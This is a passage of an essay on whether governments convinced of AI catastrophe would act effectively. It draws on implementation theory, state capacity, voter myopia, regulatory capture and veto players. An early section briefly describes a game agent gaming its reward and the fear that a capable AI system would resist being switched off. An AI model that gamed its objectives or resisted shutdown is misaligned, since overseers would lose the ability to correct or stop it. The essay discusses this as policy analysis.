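# Would a government convinced of AI risk act on it?

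## What it means for a government to be convinced and to act

Many plans for making advanced artificial intelligence safe assume that a government convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe will act effectively to prevent one. Past dangers and present policy can both help test this assumption, but only once its terms are clear. "Convinced", "act" and even "government" can each mean several things, and people who disagree about the assumption often have different meanings in mind.

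Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two kinds of catastrophe at issue are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to launch cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. In loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, traces the worry about control to badly specified goals. Developers who rewarded a program for collecting points in a racing game found that it circled to gather points instead of heading for the finish. This is harmless in a game, but the fear is that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would try to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach its goal while off. The commentary treated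 that danger as distant and described policymakers in July 2025 as inclined to dismiss it as speculative.

### Grades of conviction

A government is convinced in the full sense when it has a settled belief that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and that belief shows in its assessments, budgets and priorities as well as in its speeches. Speeches require the least commitment, since a prime minister can tell a conference that AI could end civilisation and talk only about growth the next month. An official risk assessment requires more, because an agency has to gather evidence, put its name to a judgement and defend it to sceptical colleagues. Ranking the danger above rival priorities requires the most, because the government then has to give up something else, whether money, a trade goal or a military programme.

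Even a legal duty to do something is weak evidence that a government gives it priority, because an agency can be told to do one more thing without being told to put it first. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, an essay on how the American government itself uses AI, Jennifer Pahlka (2024) points out that agencies must comply with every mandate that legislators and presidents have piled up over decades.

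If an observer counts a government as convinced only when it has imposed strict rules, then "convinced governments act" becomes true by definition and no evidence could count against it. The observer therefore has to judge conviction by signs that a government could show without regulating anybody: what its intelligence services report, how many specialists it hires, what it funds, and which subjects its cabinet discusses.

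### Whose conviction

People commonly speak of a government as if it were one person. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1968) argued that this leaves a lot out. He imagined an observer who sees chess moves on a screen but not who makes them. The observer assumes one player with one plan, but the moves might come from several organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or from several players who share the pieces, want different things and bargain over each move. Allison applied all three models to the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 and got three different explanations of it. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the models' internal logic and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. That is a serious objection to using them as theories, but the observation that a government has parts which may disagree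 does not depend on them.

The parts of a government that matter for AI are its head, the legislature, the agencies and the courts. A president may fear loss of control while most legislators think the companies are exaggerating. A security agency may consider AI-assisted cyberattacks a grave threat while the trade ministry worries mainly about losing exports. Judges can decide whether the law permits what the executive has ordered without having an opinion about AI. Each of these bodies can be a veto point, meaning that it can block a measure. It is therefore incomplete to say that a government "is convinced" without saying which office holds the belief and what that office can do alone.

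### The ladder of action

Action comes in grades too. The table sets them out by what they demand of a company that develops frontier AI.

| Rung | What the government does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Declares the danger serious | Nothing |
| Research institute | Pays staff to study and test models | Nothing, unless it agrees to give access |
| Voluntary commitment | Obtains a public promise from companies | Keep its word, with no legal penalty for breaking it |
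| Reporting duty | Requires developers to disclose tests, incidents or large training runs | Report, under penalty |
| Licence or stop order | Makes training or release depend on permission, or orders a halt | Wait for permission, or stop |
| Prohibition | Outlaws a kind of system or use | Refrain from building or offering it |

The reporting duty, the fourth rung, is the first binding measure, meaning a rule or order that developers must obey under penalty. A government that has reached only the third rung has not yet compelled any developer to do anything.

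A measure higher on the ladder demands more but does not necessarily remove more danger. A ban that inspectors cannot verify may achieve less than a reporting requirement backed by a competent office. Lower rungs also support higher ones. A licensing authority needs tests to base its decisions on, and a research institute may supply them. But an institute can also be a substitute for regulation, and for a year or more outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart.

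### State capacity

Once a government has decided, what it can do depends on state capacity, its ability to carry out decisions through staff, information, money, legal powers and enforcement. Two distinctions from political sociology and political science help clarify this concept.

Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. His example is the Red Queen, who can have anybody beheaded, provided the person is at hand. A government would need despotic power to order a training run halted tonight without consultation, and infrastructural power to know which data centres are running it and check that they have stopped.

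Despotic and infrastructural power vary separately, and Mann derived four ideal types of state from them. Feudal states are low on both, and authoritarian states are high on both. Imperial states, such as Rome, have despotic power but little infrastructural power. He called capitalist democracies bureaucratic, meaning despotically weak and infrastructurally strong. They can tax incomes at source but cannot easily override property rights or the law. He added that they are feeble in relation to dominant groups, at least by the standard of most historical states. That weakness matters for a rule that would fall on some of the world's richest companies. Despotic states do not necessarily carry out their decisions better. Mann judged that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both mobilised their societies less fully in the Second World War than Britain did. A later article, *Mann, war, and cyberspace*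 (2018), stresses that infrastructural power is reciprocal between the state and private firms, as it is when a regulator must ask a developer's own engineers what a model can do.

*What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. It divides the quality of governance into capacity and autonomy. Capacity consists of resources and the professional level of officials. An agency has more autonomy when politicians give it fewer and more general instructions. For example, an agency told only to buy a good fighter aircraft has more autonomy than one also told that the contractors must create jobs in particular districts. Too little autonomy prevents an agency from using judgement, while too much lets it choose its own goals, as the military services of Imperial Germany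 and pre-war Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best level of autonomy depends on capacity, so Fukuyama would give skilled professionals wide discretion and hold incompetent or corrupt officials to strict rules.

He also insists that capacity differs from one function of the state to another, so a country with an excellent tax office may have nobody who can evaluate a frontier model. He refuses to measure capacity by results, because results depend on the society as well as the state. Two governments with equal regulatory capacity can get different outcomes if one faces better-organised resistance. Pahlka defines state capacity more loosely, as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. That definition is good enough for everyday purposes, but in an argument it makes the claim that capable states succeed almost true by definition. To test whether capacity decides the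 outcome, one has to observe a government's staff, money, information and powers before the outcome is known.

### Technocracy

In the broad sense, a technocratic government is one in which trained experts hold office or strongly shape decisions, whether or not it is democratic. *Technocracy* (2025), an encyclopedia entry, gives Singapore as the leading example of a whole government run this way and central banking as an example in a single field. Alexiadou (2018), in *Technocratic Government and Economic Policy*, reports a much narrower definition that scholars of European cabinets use. A technocrat, in this definition, is a minister who has never held public office for a party, does not belong to one, and has recognised expertise relevant to the post. A technocratic government is one whose prime minister or most ministers are technocrats, which excludes a cabinet of elected politicians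 with doctorates.

Expertise in office might matter for action as well as understanding. Alexiadou uses a simple model from the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, in which a policymaker's effectiveness is the sum of ability and effort. An elected expert may have the ability but still hold back from an unpopular measure that would damage her career. An outsider with no party career to protect has less to lose by pressing on. Alexiadou says that whether outsiders achieve more is an empirical question, since political experience and standing in a party also make ministers effective.

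Experts bring the outlook of their own training. Most of the never-elected finance ministers in Alexiadou's data on Western Europe came from banking, finance or economics, which does not prepare them to judge a claim about loss of control over AI. Technocracy is also distinct from state capacity, because a civil service can be very able or unable to carry out orders whether or not the ministers in charge are experts.

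### From warning to effect

At least five conditions must be met before a warning about AI reduces the danger. Officials must believe the warning, and they must give it priority over other business. Someone must have, or obtain, legal authority to act. There must be a workable tool, such as a test that detects a dangerous ability or a way to verify that a developer has stopped training. Finally, someone must enforce the rule against a company that would prefer to ignore it.

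*The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) dates the start of implementation to when lawmakers have passed a law and committed funds, or a court has issued a ruling. The classic example of how much can go wrong after that is an American federal project in Oakland, California, which Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky described in a 1973 book. The project was meant to create permanent jobs for minority workers by building an aircraft hangar and terminal. In O'Toole's retelling in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the project had funding, local people seemed favourable and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the ordinary difficulties of getting a great many separate approvals and maintaining agreements after they were made.

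Their point has a simple arithmetical form. Suppose that each of the five links holds with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. If the government already believes the warning, four links remain and the figure is about 41%. At 95% per link, the full chain holds about 77% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities for AI policy. The method also has a poor record at forecasting. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) re-examined Pressman and Wildavsky's version and found that its result depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy.

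The weakest assumption is that the links are independent. A crisis can strengthen them all at once, because officials believe what they have just seen, the subject goes to the top of the agenda, legislators grant powers they had refused, and money becomes available. Fukuyama notes that the United States taxed far more heavily in the two World Wars than in peacetime, so some of its capacity went unused until the need was overriding. Suppose that half the time there is a crisis and each link holds with a probability of 95%, and half the time there is calm and each holds with a probability of 65%. The average per link is still 80%, but the whole chain holds about 77% of the time in a crisis and 12% in calm, or 44% overall. On these made-up figures, whether there is a crisis when the warning arrives matters more than the average strength of any link.

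Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A panicked legislature may grant authority quickly but write a rule that no agency can apply. Officials can also apply a sensible rule badly. Pahlka describes an American information-security law under which technical teams are supposed to choose the relevant safeguards from a list of about three hundred, but cautious officials routinely demand all of them, and the teams lose time they would otherwise spend on testing.

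Governments can also try again. If each link that fails gets a second attempt with the same 80% chance of success, the chance that the whole chain holds rises to about 82%. But retrying takes time. Pahlka cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, that a federal rule takes four years on average to pass through public notice and comment, and frontier models change a great deal in that time.

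Three positions differ over where the process leading from conviction to action to safety is likely to fail. The first is that a convinced government would act, because real belief that a catastrophe is possible would lead it to give the problem priority, powers and money. The second is that conviction is not enough, because rival goals, organised interests and veto points can stop a government that sincerely believes the warning from ever adopting a binding measure. The third is that what action achieves depends on state capacity, so two governments with the same belief and the same law may end up with very different levels of safety.

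## The case that a convinced government would act

People who expect a convinced government to act reason that most people who see a disaster coming try to avoid it, and that a government has far more money and legal power to do so than any individual. Their view doesn't require that governments already believe the warnings about AI, only that lack of belief is what keeps them from acting.

### Sleepwalk bias

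In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Later forecasters expected environmental disasters, resource shortages and mass computer failures at the turn of the millennium. Schubert thinks that most or all of these dangers were real, and that people prevented the catastrophes by working hard to avoid them.

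He suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction, in his sense, is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody takes appropriate action. Suppose that a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody does anything, that governments have a 70% chance of responding, and that their response would remove three quarters of the danger. The warning is then 60%, but the prediction is

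0.6 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.75) ≈ 0.29,

or about 29%. Anyone who mistakes the warning for a prediction will be about twice as gloomy as they should be.

Schubert thinks the confusion may persist because it is useful. Everyone knows that somebody will act, so a warning about what would happen if nobody did has little force. A flat prediction of disaster alarms people more, perhaps enough that they prevent the disaster. A later post, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, recommends conditional forecasts instead, with one probability if governments do nothing and another if they regulate strictly. The post suggests that some of the huge disagreement about AI risk may come from people silently assuming different responses.

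A reader's comment on that post points out that a forecaster can usually still find a figure that stays accurate after it is published. Suppose the true risk is 60% minus half of whatever figure forecasters announce. If they announce 60%, people become alarmed and the risk falls to 30%. If they announce 10%, people relax and the risk is 55%. If they announce 40%, the risk is 40% and the forecast is correct. People in this example respond to every forecast, but they still face a 40% chance of disaster when the forecast is accurate.

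Schubert presents sleepwalk bias as only one reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, and says other reasons may outweigh it. Specialists in existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, have long thought about these questions and may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He adds that optimistic forecasts can also turn out wrong if people believe them and stop trying.

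Readers of his post supplied counterexamples, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis, and he responded with a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast, or it may be uncertain or hard to observe, which he thought might be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Voters may see it coming but care more about something else. Conflict or free-riding may get in the way, or the problem may be technically harder than it first looked. Conviction would remove the uncertainty and, at least within the government, the competing concerns, but it wouldn't solve the problems of speed, conflict or technical difficulty.

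The claim that people overestimate sleepwalking is also not based on a count of cases. One commenter noted that testing it properly would require a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, but the examples on both sides are ones that somebody happened to remember.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett applied the argument to AI. He objected to scenarios in which humanity barely notices what AI is doing. In one, a malicious user has an AI model create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills and do not expect each one to lead to worse, whereas this harm would come from a new technology that grows more powerful every year. Barnett thought events were proving Schubert right. By November 2023, AI had done very little damage, yet President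 Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit and Congress had held hearings.

President Trump revoked the order, Barnett's main example, in January 2025, but Barnett's forecast extends to 2035. He gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before then, with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. He worried more about bad drafting than about inaction, and pointed to the 1998 American copyright law, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the copying itself infringed nobody's rights.

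### What forecasters got wrong in 2020

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2020, compared forecasts of a feeble response with what governments and citizens actually did during the coronavirus pandemic. Its author had expected countries to respond slowly and incoherently, and thought they had, but he was surprised by how strongly they reacted once they started.

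In March the economist Robin Hanson seemed to argue that most governments would fail to suppress the virus if they copied only surface features of China's policy. Two months later, countries from New Zealand to Germany had initially suppressed it using only some of China's measures. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown. Their advice helped to delay one, but compliance was higher than expected. Government modellers predicted that London would run out of intensive-care capacity, but it did not. On 1 March Wei Dai, a well-known contributor to the forum, predicted that 190–760 million people would eventually die. By the time of the essay, the forecasting organisation Good Judgment put the probability of more than 80 million deaths at 1%.

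Some of this has a medical explanation. Early data suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need hospital treatment. The true share was much lower, and that error alone would have made the death forecasts too high. But according to the essay, the hospital figures cannot explain mistakes about how many people would catch the virus or which measures governments would impose. Early estimates of how fast the virus spread were roughly accurate, but the pessimists had underestimated how strong the reaction would be.

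The essay calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, mock Latin from a Terry Pratchett novel for "we who are about to die don't want to". Governments and individuals have a consistent, largely unplanned aversion to imminent danger, which is stronger than many observers had supposed but fades once the threat is less immediate. People stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when they fell, which kept R in the United States close to 1 without much direction from anyone. Government planning lowered R further, to 0.6–0.8 in the European lockdowns and 0.4 in Wuhan's.

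The essay uses imaginary viruses to illustrate the limits of this effect. The real virus began with an R of 3 or 4, and the European lockdowns cut that by roughly four fifths. The same cut would have reduced an R of 2 to 0.4 and ended the outbreak quickly. An R of 8 would have fallen only to 1.6, and the disease would have kept spreading even though people were doing everything they could.

The essay has two weaknesses as evidence about governments. First, the author chose the forecasts, many of them from his own online circle, and he reports that professional-grade forecasters and the prediction site Metaculus had consistently expected fewer than ten million deaths. The best forecasters may therefore never have had the bias. Second, as a reader pointed out in a comment, people who stayed at home to protect themselves also protected the public. A company that halts the training of a frontier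 model gives up a great deal to protect everyone a little, which is closer to the situation where fear alone does not produce cooperation.

### What safety is worth to people now alive

A government could also act from calculation rather than fear. The essay on the pandemic quotes an interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill estimated that Americans, if they cared only about themselves, should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. He thought a government would ignore a danger of that size only if its reasoning had gone wildly wrong.

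Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, did the sum with the methods that American agencies use to judge road-safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the risk over the next hundred years they rely mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

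1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

which corresponds to about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then price a package of preventive measures that includes vaccines and protective equipment, a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. The items total $319.6 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which means it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe in the coming decade.

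| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Share going to Americans already alive | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

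The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", which agencies derive from the amounts people pay or accept for small changes in risk. If 10,000 people will each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they will pay $7 million to prevent one death among them. The $7 million is the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. The 7% discount rate is the highest that federal agencies have to apply, and the calculation counts the whole cost at the start and the benefit only at the end.

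The last row of the table shows that the argument does not depend on concern for distant generations. Philosophers who worry about existential risk often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which leaves many voters unmoved. Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $517 billion for a cost of $400 billion while counting only people alive today in the United States. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points rather than 0.1. With that larger reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

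The AI part of the package is cheap, budgeted at up to $10 billion over the decade. On the table's cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans alone would cover that cost if the spending reduced the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 50,000.

Nobody can measure the 0.1-point cut, and the authors call the AI risk estimates the most speculative of the three. If the total risk were a tenth of what they suppose, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut. More importantly for what a convinced government would do, they priced research and equipment but not a binding measure such as a stop order on large training runs. The main loss from such an order would be the medicines, products and profits that the halted systems might have produced. The authors say that very cautious regulation of technology would burden people now alive, and they list it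 among policies that a democracy would not sustain.

Governments have not, however, acted as the calculation implies they should. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States is "seriously underspending" and put its spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year. They blame the difficulty of imagining such events and a lack of incentives, since a politician who works for a safer world bears much of the burden and receives a tiny share of the benefit. The low spending on AI can be explained by the government not being convinced of the risk, but that explanation works less well for pandemics. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and they found that funding to prevent future pandemics had not risen much since, even though Covid-19 had killed over a million Americans.

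### States and rival power

Governments also care about their own power. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), a post on the same forum, predicts that they will worry about this sooner than about extinction. A company with an AGI could invent weapons and other technologies faster than any ministry, and states do not usually let private firms hold power that rivals their own. When officials recognised how nuclear weapons and missiles could change the balance of power, they took control of both and tried to keep others from getting them. The post estimates that these efforts slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, while the attempt to control cryptography failed.

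On this account, a government could start without any new law. Officials might visit the leading laboratories and ask to follow their progress, and the companies would know that refusal could bring legal trouble. Later the government could use laws on exports of military technology, or the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The legal case is weak because the author disclaims any expertise in law and took the list of usable statutes from two chatbots. The general point that governments find powers in a crisis does not depend on that list.

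This argument probably gives the best reason to expect forceful action, because national security officials have to think about threats before voters do. But it is a reason to expect government control of AI, which is different from safety. A government that takes over the leading laboratories because AGI is a source of power has a reason to keep building it. The author concedes this. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances for a reckless developer to lose control of a system or for a malicious one to use it, but a government project could also provoke a race with another state and give a few people enormous power. He is unsure whether the change would be good overall or whether governments would act in time.

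### Leaders trained as engineers

The technocratic version of the argument is that some governments would act more readily than others, and the people who make it nearly always have China in mind. In their view, leaders with technical training can follow an argument about how a complex system fails, so they believe a sound warning sooner. If these leaders also face few veto points, they can issue an order quickly. If they plan over decades, they will make sacrifices now for safety later, and if they can command firms, they can enforce the order.

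The fullest statement of this case is a reader's comment on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), a post by a Chinese writer using the name Lao Mein. The commenter, a Westerner who had done business in China, wrote that most senior Chinese leaders are engineers. He said that in private conversation they engage easily with concerns about safety and knock-on effects when these are put in scientific terms, and that they are better than Western leaders at telling credible experts from others. He also credited them with carrying out decades-long plans and changing course very fast once they have decided to. He recalled paying his rent with shoeboxes full of banknotes under Hu Jintao, and said the country then seemed to go almost cashless overnight.

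The commenter offers little other evidence. He doesn't say how many engineers hold office or cite a case in which a leader's training changed a decision about a catastrophic risk, and he labels part of the claim as his opinion. The switch to mobile payment shows that a convenient and profitable technology can spread quickly in China, but restraining a profitable technology is a different task.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, is the most prominent person to make the claim. In *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, a summary of a Financial Times report, Chang and Hsiao write that he praised Chinese leaders for their engineering backgrounds and said many officials there understand the existential risk better than their Western counterparts do. He cited invitations to Shanghai, where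 he had discussed the danger. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes one such visit, in July 2025, when Hinton and other experts met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary. Chen spoke of a governance framework and also called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development. Hinton is a good judge of whether an official has understood him, but he is less well placed to know what the official does afterwards. Hosts who invite a famous scientist to talk about danger are also probably not typical of their government.

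Lao Mein's post takes the opposite view from the comment beneath it. He dismissed a Chinese guideline on AI, which some Western readers had taken as a sign of concern, as public relations. He thought China wanted to win. While the United States was trying to cripple China's AI industry, he thought, no scientist would tell a friend in the Politburo that China should slow down because a few people on the American fringe wanted a treaty. His post also cites almost nothing, as another reader complained.

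Some of the replies made arguments that did not depend on engineers. One reader argued that the Communist Party would see AI as a threat to political stability whether it came from China or America, and might therefore welcome limits on both even if it gave no thought to human extinction. Another observed that anything that threatens humanity also threatens the Party. Lao Mein doubted this, at least in the near term, because people in China must register under their real identity before they can post online. This still seems a stronger argument than the one from education, because a ruling party's wish to stay in power does not depend on what its members studied.

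*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the first post in a planned series on Chinese views of AI, notes that policy does not all come from Xi Jinping and that officials in Beijing do not fully control Chinese companies, which qualifies the picture of a state that simply commands its firms. These impressions cannot settle what China's government has done about frontier AI or whether technocratic states have handled other dangers better, which are matters of record.

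### Danger that nobody can see yet

The main objection to this position comes from the pandemic essay itself. The aversion to danger it describes is short-term and needs a visible threat. In January and February 2020, when cheap measures might have worked, most governments did very little. A government that acts only when hospitals are filling up is acting from fear rather than settled belief. The essay does not expect the aversion to help where safety depends on advance planning, and suggests that it may be weaker still for AI, because people inherit a disgust at disease but nothing similar for a misbehaving computer program.

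Defenders can answer that the threat from AI will become visible. Barnett expects capabilities to grow noticeably over years, while researchers demonstrate failures in particular models and regulators tighten the rules as the evidence builds. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* imagines a less orderly response, in which officials ignore the specialists and several small disasters, then panic and impose bans that might come just before the crisis or just too late. One reader of the essay suggested that experts draft good policies in advance, because leaders in a crisis adopt whatever is already available.

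The other answer is that some officials do respond to dangers that nobody can see. The post on government control of AGI points out that nuclear weapons prompted an enormous state effort while they were still theoretical. This shows that a government can act on a scientific argument alone, at great expense and in secret, but the government responded to that argument by trying to build the weapon before an enemy could.

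Even a timely panic may not be enough, because the fear has to last as long as the rule it produces. A government can sign an order to stop a training run in a day, but keeping the order effective takes years of inspections. Another reader of the pandemic essay expected any late ban on AI to hold for several years at most, because better algorithms would steadily reduce the need for the restricted computing power.

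## The case that conviction is not enough

People who think conviction is not enough point out that officials who believe the warnings about AI still answer to voters, hear more from organised interests than from the public, need other officials' consent and can attend to only a few subjects at a time. Political scientists and economists studied these obstacles long before frontier AI became a concern.

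### Votes for relief, none for prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether voters reward politicians who spend money to prevent disasters. It compares county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each vote. That spending covered both relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning. The regression controls for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so in effect it compares each county with itself at other elections.

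Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

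The neglected spending was the better investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so each dollar saved

(0.105% × $47 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 after counting later cycles, with allowances for interest and for projects wearing out. They caution that this is an average, and that the next dollar would probably buy less because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

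They also tested several explanations for the voters' indifference. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others, so credit going to a later president probably does not explain it. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief spent on collective work such as clearing debris. Protection from an AI catastrophe is also a collective benefit.

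*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise disaster prevention and 20% wanted it to prioritise relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. In general elections between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven disaster-prevention measures (82%) that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them over a similar period.

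The two studies are compatible, because the survey respondents were told what each governor had done. At a real election, voters may know about a relief cheque and never have heard of a levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation. But his respondents were weighing prevention against taxes and other programmes. Voters might answer differently about a stop order on AI training, which would mean giving up products and perhaps medicines.

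Defenders of the first position can reply that voters punish visible failure, but fear of blame can make a government better at rescue without making it better at prevention. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that news coverage of the mishandled early response did lasting damage, and that was a failure of rescue rather than prevention. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told them that the government had shifted towards relief partly because critics had complained about poor help for victims after earlier disasters. Rescue would be of little use after the worst kind of AI catastrophe.

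A minister's conviction doesn't make prevention more visible to voters, although a convinced minister may work harder to publicise it. In the late 1990s, FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since other differences between the counties could explain it.

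### A few firms against everyone else

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $30 to each of 330 million Americans. The public would gain $9.9 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has $1 billion at stake and will hire lobbyists. A citizen who spends an evening writing to her senator probably gives up more than $30 worth of time, and she would benefit anyway if others wrote instead.

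The economist Mancur Olson set out this problem of collective action in 1965. George Stigler concluded from Olson's work that a compact group of producers will organise better than scattered consumers, according to ProMarket (2021), a magazine from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that industries often seek regulation and that, as a rule, regulation "is designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Later writers called this regulatory capture. In Stigler's account, firms usually prefer control over who may enter their market to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new rivals who take a share of it.

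His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms had fallen for decades, even though the freight they carried had grown immensely and regulators had recently been receiving more than 5,000 applications for new licences a year. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 if it served only one.

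Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker. He found that states set looser weight limits for trucks where railway hauls were longer. Trucks competed less with trains over long distances, so he took this as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that hauls may also be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. They add that American industries opposed many of the new environmental and consumer rules of the period but failed to stop them, and that the government deregulated airlines and trucking soon afterwards. Capture is therefore a serious risk for a regulator, but not inevitable.

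Stigler expected firms to ask for rules that keep newcomers out, so the fact that AI companies sometimes ask for regulation doesn't refute him. A licence that costs $50 million would be a minor expense for a giant company but would put a start-up out of business, and it may do nothing to reduce the danger in the giant company's own laboratory. But a rule can also benefit an industry and protect the public at once, and Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for assuming that the two interests conflict.

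In a comment on Maxwell Tabarrok's post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo feared that rules built around tests and safety fixes would produce a selective pause that spared the large companies that most needed to stop. He thought a general pause would be harder to capture than a more nuanced policy, but he didn't expect a general pause to happen, because he thought the corporations were too powerful.

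Deeper conviction only helps a little with this problem. A convinced official is harder to dissuade, but she will also propose stricter rules, which cost the companies more and give them a stronger reason to oppose them.

### The least willing participant

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) why some governments change policy much less easily than others. His "veto players" are the people and bodies with the power to block a change. Each accepts a proposal only if it is closer than the existing law to what that player wants.

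Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10 and the existing law is at 2. A president who wants 8 will accept anything stricter than the existing law. A first chamber that wants 5 will accept anything up to 8, since 8 is as far from 5 as 2 is. A second chamber that wants 3 will accept nothing above 4, so the new law can be no stricter than 4. If the president becomes more alarmed and wants 10, the limit is still 4. If the second chamber moves to 6, the limit rises to 8.

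The example also shows that an extra veto point does not always make change harder. A committee that wants 4 would accept anything up to 6, so it adds no obstacle, because the second chamber already rejects anything above 4. But a committee that wants 1 would block any tightening at all. In Tsebelis's theory, an extra veto player never makes change easier, and it makes change harder only if it disagrees with the proposal more than the existing players do.

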